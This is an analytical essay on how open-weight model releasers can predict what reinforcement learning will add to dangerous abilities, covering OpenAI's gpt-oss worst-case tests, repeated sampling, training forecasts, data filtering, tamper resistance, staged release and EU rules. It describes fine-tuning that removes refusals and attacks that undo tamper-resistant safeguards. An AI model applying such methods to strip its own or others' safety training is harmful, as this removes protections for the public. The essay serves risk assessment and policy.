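A company may foresee that RL will improve its model, but not by how much or in which abilities. Since R1-Zero appeared in January 2025, every releaser has had good reason to expect that reasoning RL will make a capable base model better at mathematics and code. The size of the gain is harder to predict, as Z.ai found when Prime Intellect got six to eight points more out of the same base model. A gain in mathematics also doesn't show whether the model could become better at breaking into computers or handling pathogens. A releaser can try to find out by training the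 model as an outsider would, or look for signs that take less work to get.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the best-documented attempt in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has technical skill, good RL software, specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third risk that the company tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

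They first used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, which barely reduced its general ability. They then used more RL to make it as capable as possible in each field. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 contest challenges, in which a player attacks a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text.

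In biology, the researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below (80%) | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Below (54%) | Behind | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
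| Long answers about biological threats | Above (about 20%) | Behind | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Below (36.4%) | Behind | Ahead |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports figures for a slightly later version of the model, shows o3 ahead on the first test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528.

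The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model's slight improvement on professional-level challenges could be due to chance, and it finished three points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided, and the two OpenAI documents conflict on whether any succeeded with hints. The researchers also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but nothing they tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code on a private machine, but would risk discovery on a live system.

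The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available in open models but would not substantially advance it, and they said the results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests and found that the model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Three outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined a request to give the model several attempts and keep the best one in every test, because it expected little benefit from the extra work.

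### A finished model as the starting point

OpenAI started from a model that had already been through extensive RL. At its highest effort setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8% on the 2024 AIME problems without tools, whereas DeepSeek's V3 base model scored 15.6% before the training that produced R1-Zero. OpenAI's researchers expected targeted improvements and no dramatic change in general ability. The small gain in hacking fits that expectation, but it is not evidence that RL would add little to a base model, so a company that publishes a base model could not rely on this study.

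The hacking result was weak because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, which someone could train away with exercises unrelated to hacking. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and teaching the model to browse. Neither helped with hacking, where the model had never refused and seldom found anything useful online. A releaser that tested only one field would therefore have learned little about the other.

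The comparison with o3 is out of date. Even in August 2025, o3 was not OpenAI's highest standard, since the company was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. By April 2026, as Thinking Machines notes, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. A model could be far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still look safe beside Mythos, so a releaser today would learn more by testing its model on a fixed set of tasks it is worried about.

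OpenAI's researchers also didn't train the rival open models in the same way, and they say their comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do. This means the marginal risk of gpt-oss may have been even smaller than it looked.

### Inkling and other tests in 2026

Thinking Machines tested its two Inkling models on a wider range of harms in 2026, but did not push them as far. Its staff checked what the models knew about weapons and hacking, whether they could use that knowledge, and how they answered harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users.

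Thinking Machines' own fine-tuning only trained the models to comply, which corresponds to the first half of OpenAI's method. The gpt-oss biology results show that such training can matter a good deal. Thinking Machines knew of the fuller version, since it cites OpenAI's study and credits OpenAI with the framework for such tests.

The company gave a reason for running a less demanding test. The Inkling models are not among the most capable, and it mainly wanted to know whether they would add to the risk from existing open models. It concluded that they probably would not. That conclusion is persuasive if Inkling responds to training much as its rivals do, but training the models only to comply with requests can't establish that. The assessment also gives no scores, so outsiders can't see how close the comparison was.

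Thinking Machines can also learn from Tinker, its service that lets customers train models while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company describes this kind of hosted training as a possible stage before full release. A releaser that offered it for a few months would see what outsiders achieved with their own data, but would miss anyone who waited for the weights and trained in private.

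Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions first, and that Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In their framework, they consider testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary for any open-weight release, but they give no scores from such a test for GLM-5.3. If Z.ai ran one, that would still be an advance on earlier practice. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba making any special effort to bring out dangerous abilities in the 2025 models it compared.

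### Asking the same question hundreds of times

A releaser could estimate what reasoning RL would add to its model without a training run by giving the model each task many times. This kind of training strengthens correct answers that a model already produces occasionally, so those answers should show which tasks it could learn to solve reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models they were trained from overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues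 also read the reasoning for the hardest problems in an easier set. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it got right, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model's existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. If that were always true, a releaser could find the limit of any later RL gain without training anything. The limit would not apply to someone who trained the model on a stronger model's answers, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3, because Yue and colleagues also found that such training adds new ways of reasoning.

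Later research suggests that the limit is less strict. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during RL, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so the overall score did not show the gains. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that RL on small chess models mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

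Researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning (RL) can extend a model's abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new skills out of simpler ones the model has already mastered. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, but holds that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model further. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) says it is unclear to what extent RL can create knowledge the model lacks. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that RL sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

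Repeated sampling is therefore most useful to a releaser as a warning. If a model breaks into a test network once in 256 attempts, the releaser should expect that someone could train it to succeed regularly. If it fails all 256 times, that is some reassurance, but it doesn't guarantee that training couldn't make the model succeed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this use of the method. Snapshots of a model in training that had higher pass@k scores before RL generally had higher scores afterwards.

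### Models with the same score can respond differently

An ordinary test score, from one attempt at each question, is a much worse guide to how a model will perform after RL. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two snapshots of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions saved during training. Both snapshots solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same RL, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

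Mao and colleagues define the quantity that a releaser would like to know:

potential gain = reachable score − current score

The reachable score is the highest average result that any permitted training method could achieve within a stated budget. It depends on the budget and on which methods and data are permitted. A trial run gives only a minimum for this score. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks on a model as giving "tighter upper bounds" on its worst behaviour. OpenAI more carefully calls its hacking results probable lower bounds in the model card, because better tools or methods might improve them.

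Qwen models show an extreme response to training. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, which gave the model no information about the correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

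One explanation is that training with random rewards happened to strengthen a useful habit Qwen already had, reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that Qwen's earlier training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own experiments on these models avoided such overlap. Mao and colleagues also got large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems with a late OLMo snapshot, so leaked answers can't fully explain the gains.

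The Qwen result shows that Alibaba could have discovered before release, with an inexpensive test, that its model was unusually easy to improve. But it could also have overestimated the value of the improvement, because the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

A single training run can also mislead a releaser. Mao and colleagues trained the same OLMo snapshot 16 times with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80%. An attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result. Results seem to vary much less between runs when a good recipe is used with correct rewards.

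### Forecasts from part of a training run

The most direct evidence for that steadiness comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who did the work largely at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise during RL, and fitted this curve:

score after training = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

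C is the computing spent on RL, M is the value of C at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling is the score the recipe would approach with unlimited computing. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, M equal to 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. Most of the gain comes early, with the model reaching 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 20,000 and 56% after 45,000.

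Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. They did the same for a larger Llama model, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the result at 45,000. Three runs with the same recipe had ceilings within about two percentage points of one another. The method also worked for code.

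A company could therefore stop a test run halfway and predict fairly well how it would have ended. But it would have to pay for the first half, and the forecast would apply only to that training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better in short runs end up worse in long ones. They also predicted scores on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, so their results are weaker evidence about an ability the model never practised.

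Forecasts of other people's runs have been less reliable. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares several forecasting methods with the assumption that a model's score will not change. Fitted curves had about 20% less error than that assumption on one group of RL runs and about 26% more on another. A specialised forecasting program improved when it was given half of a run instead of a fifth, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, did not.

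Some useful information is available before any RL starts. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of many sizes and found that those which predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after a given amount of RL. In a mathematics model with a billion weights, longer pretraining also led to higher scores and faster improvement. Every releaser has such pretraining measurements for its own models. But Shen and colleagues could not estimate from their short runs how high scores could eventually go, because that requires running RL until the gains start to slow.

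The choice of test also affects whether a forecast is possible. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two computer games. They could predict results at up to a hundred times the computing power, but only after replacing the games' raw scores with a ranking of the agents against one another. They also found irregularities in one game and argue that no such scaling law will hold for every task. When every model scores zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, a releaser can't tell whether its model is one step from success or twenty. The AISI test would give a forecaster more information because it counts how many of 32 steps a model completes.

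### Which abilities will improve

Releasers know most about fields where a program can check answers, because they train their own models on mathematics and code. But the gains are uneven even within one field. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 training runs from many groups on two small base models, looking at competition problems that the base models rarely solved. Duan is affiliated with Z.ai, among other institutions.

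Different groups' reinforcement learning runs on the same base model tended to improve performance on the same problems, even when the groups used different algorithms. But the correlation between the two base models' gains was only 0.25. A company therefore can't rely on another company's test of a different model, but it can use one run on its own model to learn something about what other people's runs on that model will improve.

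For both base models, measures available before training predicted gains less well than results from a single model that another group had already trained. Duan tested three of these early measures: how often the base model solved a problem, the probability it assigned to a correct solution, and whether a larger model could solve the problem. The best of them explained only 30% of the predictable differences in gains for one base model and 24% for the other. This is a strong reason for a releaser to do a trial run instead of relying on tests of the base model. The evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 1.5 billion weights, so it may not carry over fully to hacking or to much larger models.

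A releaser can still compare its models on tasks where no program can check the answers. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Alibaba, gave base models a good answer and a deliberately flawed one and checked which they favored. The tests covered medicine, law, finance, creative writing, and tasks with complicated instructions. The results had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the models' performance after post-training, while ordinary knowledge tests predicted it poorly. The method also picked out a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights that beat an older one with 7 billion after RL.

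This ranks models without predicting their exact scores, but a ranking would help a company decide which of its models need closer testing. The company could write similar pairs of answers about dangerous laboratory work, with suitable security. Li and colleagues did not try that, and a model that recognises a sound protocol may still be unable to write one.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines existing RL-trained models to approximate what training on a new reward would produce, without doing the training. In principle, a company that has already trained internal versions of its model for code and computer use could also combine them to estimate the effect of a reward for hacking. The estimate would be less reliable the more the new reward differed from the old ones.

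With these methods, a releaser can predict gains better in some fields than in others. It can foresee large gains in mathematics and code, and can forecast their size if it does part of a training run. It can probably foresee gains in hacking too, because hacking draws on programming skill and programs can check the results. However, OpenAI's small gain shows that the size depends heavily on the starting model. Biology is the hardest to predict, because the available tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting on paper.

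### What a test costs

The cost depends on how much certainty the releaser wants. The rough figures below assume $6 per GPU-hour for the GB200 chips that Khatri and colleagues used, the same rate used earlier for the similar B200.

| Method | Approximate cost | What the releaser learns |
|---|---|---|
| 256 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks | About 5% as many answers as R1-Zero's training produced | Abilities already within reach |
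| First half of a 16,000-hour RL run on a model with 8 billion weights | $48,000 | The likely result of one recipe |
| A full 100,000-hour run on the same model | $600,000 | The actual result of one recipe |
| An attack with the budget OpenAI imagined | $1 million or more | A serious attempt at the worst case in a field |

Computing is only part of the expense. OpenAI needed experts to assemble its biology data, and it also needed scientists with doctorates to set a human standard, 19 for one test and 12 for another. It also had an RL system that few companies could match, and its model card suggests that this system made the results stronger evidence.

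Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI can easily afford all of this. For DeepSeek, a $1 million test would have added about 18% to V3's $5.6 million training bill, a substantial but affordable increase. A university that spent $500,000 on a model could not pay another $1 million to attack it. It could afford repeated sampling and perhaps half the cost of a small RL run.

Small models are also the cheapest for outsiders to improve. Tse and colleagues divide possible users into ordinary people, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. They note that the largest models take a lot of computing and expertise to run and retrain, which limits who can misuse them. All four groups can use and retrain a small model, and its releaser is the least able to test for what they might do with it. But small models usually can't become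 as capable as large ones, so a regulator could reasonably begin by asking for inexpensive sampling and require a full training test only if the model sometimes succeeded at dangerous tasks.

### How long the results last

Part of OpenAI's comparison was out of date before the company finished it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, after SecureBio had completed its tests against R1-0528. OpenAI added the newer models to its own comparisons and found that they had caught up with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology tests.

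Training recipes change almost as fast. In October 2025, nine months after R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues reported a recipe with a higher performance ceiling than those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. In one experiment, just using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model work for longer also raised it. An estimate made with DeepSeek's recipe in January would therefore have been too low by the autumn.

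Some test results should stay valid longer than others. Duan's runs used different algorithms but improved performance on many of the same problems, so a test may still show which abilities will grow even after its estimate of how much they will grow is out of date. A success found by repeated sampling stays valid for those weights, but a releaser would need to recheck failures because a later method may succeed where the releaser's did not.

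Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training data, post-training methods, design, tools or release method changes materially. That works well for the next version of a model, but for weights that are already public, the duty to test again would also have to depend on what outsiders have learned to do.

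## What a releaser could do to reduce the risk

A test before release matters only if a bad result can change what the company does, and the company has fewer options as publication approaches. It has to decide what to leave out of the training text before pretraining starts. Changing that text after finding a problem in the finished weights would mean pretraining again, which would have cost DeepSeek another $5.3 million for V3. The company can still try to make the existing weights resist harmful retraining. It can also change the release by withholding the base model, widening access in stages, hosting the model or attaching licence terms.

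### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A model can't repeat a fact it never encountered, so a releaser can try to filter dangerous subjects out of the pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch to know little about biological threats, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. They measured that knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the data for the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

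The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but scored no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the other protections.

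In absolute terms the barrier is still low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of those fine-tuning runs takes about ten GPU-hours, or $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. NousCoder's training took more than 400 times as many GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap and think the text may be the main obstacle. The biology materials they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

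Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also ran an experiment on models that process proteins instead of language. They left viral proteins out of the training data and found that this hurt performance on those proteins more in larger models, with almost no effect on other proteins. But once they had the removed sequences to train on, they could restore their largest model's lost performance for about $80.

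*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a more precise filter, which removes individual words and phrases and keeps the rest of each document. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models have no dangerous abilities to measure. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model would learn with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about a thirtieth of the computing. The word-by-word filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but did no noticeable harm in other subjects.

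Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text a model with a billion weights needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one:

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million tokens |
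| Removing documents, then erasing knowledge after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing individual medical words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

The last figure is 20 times the first but only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. On medical questions, the suppressed model's lead over the one with the word-by-word filter had disappeared by the end of the fine-tuning.

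Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute even the original result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that the Deep Ignorance models' apparent resistance comes from how their weights are represented, though their evidence comes from short training runs. Results may also depend on how a company filters. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

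Outsiders can rarely judge a company's filtering, because developers publish little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained exactly what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, reports the removal of personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for particular harms to future work.

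### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

In all these experiments, the attacker trained the model on material that contained the missing knowledge. Reasoning RL supplies no such material and depends on the model's occasional successes, so it should be less effective against a filter that removed specific facts. Thinking Machines points out that much of biology consists of protocols, conditions and results that a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out for itself. If success depends on a laboratory finding that the model never read about, the model will seldom guess it, and a program usually couldn't check the guess.

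That protection weakens when the model can look things up. Much of OpenAI's gain in biology came from teaching gpt-oss to browse the web, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. An extra safeguard prevented this, but it failed when they also fine-tuned the model. They add that a person who can search for the passage may not need the model's help. However, human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model without background knowledge would also search worse.

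Hacking depends much more on general skill. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and independent work. A releaser could delete every article about computer attacks and still have a model that reads code, notices mistakes and runs programs. A downstream trainer could give that model practice computers and reward it for breaking in. The trainer would not need the expensive text that O'Brien and colleagues see as the main obstacle, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. Removing code from the training data might work, but it would also remove the coding ability many customers want most.

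Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security. Thinking Machines warns that even in biology, a capable model may deduce what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users, since a vaccine researcher may need the same virology as an attacker. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep that knowledge for some users. During pretraining, they put most of what the model learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language into separate modules. A company could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the full version for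 people it trusts. This worked nearly as well as training a separate filtered model for each case, and for five versions it needed a fifth of the computing. It also worked better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights. They measured how well a model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could carry out attacks, and they concede that heavily overlapping skills may be impossible to separate. They allowed an attacker only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning and expect that further fine-tuning would restore some of the knowledge. They also don't know how later post-training would affect the separation, so their method is unproven against reasoning RL.

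### Training that resists tampering

A releaser that finds a problem after pretraining can try to build resistance into the existing weights. Some methods aim to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, while others aim to make it damage the model's general ability so badly that the model becomes useless.

Neither approach has held up well. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen recent methods and tested six on four open models. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful after the attack than before. Most of the defences only delayed the change, though one method kept harmful answers rare on one model, and some attacks also made the model less capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had added defences. For every model, at least one kind of tampering made it much more willing to answer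 harmful requests while leaving most of its ability intact.

The inventors of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods survive thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the best have lasted several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The longer-lasting ones tended to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, which harms every honest user. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 or gpt-oss.

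Reasoning RL is even harder to defend against in this way. Zloczower, Hossain and their colleagues mainly measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. To prevent a dangerous gain in hacking, the defence would have to stop the model from learning to attack software while still letting someone like Nous Research improve its programming, even though both kinds of training involve many of the same skills. A releaser that uses one of these methods should therefore run its adversarial tests on the protected model, and train it for longer than the defence's designers assumed an attacker would.

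### Publishing only the finished model

Withholding the base model takes a releaser almost no effort, and it can hinder others who want to train the model further. Prime Intellect could not have made INTELLECT-3 the way it did if Z.ai had released only the finished version of its model.

But a trainer can also start from a finished model, as Nous Research did with Qwen3-14B. RL usually adds less to a finished model, but the danger depends on how capable the model ends up, so starting from one may save an attacker time.

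A base model could still be more useful to a skilled trainer than a finished one. Results from Yue and colleagues suggest that RL can narrow the range of solutions a model tries, whereas someone with the base model could choose which solutions to strengthen. The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found signs that base and finished models differ in how well they resist tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

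Withholding the base model would hurt researchers more than attackers. Yue and colleagues could not have made their comparison without base models, and much of what a careful releaser can now predict about RL comes from studies like theirs. Withholding the base might make sense for a model that responds unusually strongly to RL, if the releaser had tested both versions and found the finished one much harder to improve. Otherwise, it is a poor substitute for deciding whether to publish the model at all.

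### Widening access in stages

A staged release lets a company stop before it publishes the weights, which it can't undo. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a small group using the model on the company's own servers, then gives the public monitored access, and may end with open weights. Selected defenders would get early access so they could find and repair weaknesses, and selected safety researchers could examine the weights.

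Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to firms including Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, along with $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix flaws in their software before such models became widely available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic did not go on to publish the weights, but a company planning an open release could first do something similar on a smaller budget.

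Casper and colleagues discuss an option in which the company publishes part of the model and keeps the rest on its servers. Users would have to exchange data with the company for every token, which would slow the model down. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Researchers know little about how hard this would be with a large model.

These stages give defenders time to prepare and the releaser time to repeat its tests with newer training recipes, but they don't make the weights any more resistant to reasoning RL once they are public. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, further waiting achieves little. The delay hurts honest users, especially small firms and foreign researchers who are unlikely to get early access, and an open model can lose much of its value in six months. Thinking Machines says the stages must move quickly to be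 useful, and it has not yet decided what evidence should be required to move a model to the next stage.

### Hosting the model instead of publishing it

A company can also let customers train a model without giving them the weights. Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker service decide how to reward the model, so they can do reasoning RL under this arrangement too. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was selling RL fine-tuning of its closed o4-mini model by late 2025.

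Hosting gives a company more control over later gains in capability than any other option. The company can test a customer's model as it improves, watch how people use it and cut off access. Some customers will still get past the checks, as the experiment with GPT-4 showed, but the company can respond when it finds out. Casper and colleagues observe that a company using a hosted service as a trial for open release may not want to restrict the training data, because it needs to see what people would do with the weights. A company that hosts a model permanently has reason to restrict that data and would need to screen what customers train.

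If a company hosted its model without releasing the weights, customers and researchers would lose most of the benefits of open weights, and a company like Cursor would have to run its most valuable training on a supplier's computers. The company can reduce these losses by publishing the weights of a weaker model. In 2025 Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max but published those of other Qwen3 models, and OpenAI and Google also published the weights of models less capable than their best.

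If a test shows that outsiders could cheaply turn a model into a capable hacker, the only responses on this list with a good chance of preventing this are hosting the model without releasing its weights or holding it back entirely. For biological risks, the company could also filter the training text for its next model. For both risks, the benefit depends on how much better the model is than those already public.

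### Licence terms

A licence can forbid certain uses, or require anyone who retrains the model to test it and pass on the same conditions. But it can't limit what reasoning RL does to the weights, so it deters only people who expect to get caught and have something to lose. Özcan and colleagues conclude that physical access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on their use.

To enforce a licence, the releaser first has to show that a product contains its model. Casper and colleagues describe markers that developers can build into the weights, and ways to infer whether one model descends from another. But markers that are both hard to notice and hard to remove are still difficult to make. Users discovered Kimi inside Composer 2 only because Cursor had left references to it.

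A licence could still influence a company of Cursor's size. If Moonshot had required hacking tests before anyone launched a product based on Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have had good reason to run them, because it has customers and a reputation to protect. A small firm that could not afford the tests might choose a different model, and a criminal would ignore the requirement. To enforce the clause, the releaser would also have to be willing to sue, perhaps in a foreign court, over a model that it gave away.

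## How European and American AI laws divide the duty

A licence was the only way Moonshot could have required hacking tests from Cursor, but a legislature can require them from either company. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all place duties on companies that train powerful models, and use training compute to identify those companies. The European rules deal most fully with a second company that trains the model again, but they leave unclear who must anticipate the effect of a small training run like the one that produced R1-Zero.

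### What Europe requires at each level of compute

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which is the party that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free release counts as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and a release by a foreign company can count too. When a company uploads weights to a hub such as Hugging Face, the company, not the hub, is the provider.

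The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sort models mainly by compute. The Commission normally treats a model that generates text as general-purpose once its training passes 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it is a systemic-risk model. For a company that gives its weights away under a qualifying open-source licence, the levels work out like this:

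| Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Usually none, because the model does not count as general-purpose |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Both of these, plus documentation, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

The middle row is so short because of the open-source exemption. Without it, a provider at that level would also have to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to businesses that build on the model. A provider outside the EU would also need a representative there. A systemic-risk model loses the exemption, however open its licence is.

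To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a company must let anyone use, change and share the model for free, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. A licence that makes businesses seek permission once they reach a certain number of users does not qualify. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission allows proportionate safety terms restricting uses that would seriously threaten the public. A ban on using the model to attack power stations would presumably be allowed. It is less clear whether a company could require everyone who further trains the model to test its hacking ability, because the Commission's guidelines also say that people should be free to alter the model without restrictions.

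DeepSeek-V3, at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, belongs in the middle row. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone at that level to test for dangerous abilities, whether the weights are open or closed. The exemption removes paperwork that a closed competitor would have to do.

A company whose model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may have to do so before training starts, since it plans its computing in advance. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards at this stage, because the Commission classifies the model by what it can do without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

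### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission set a test. A downstream trainer becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

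Sometimes the trainer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a fixed amount:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

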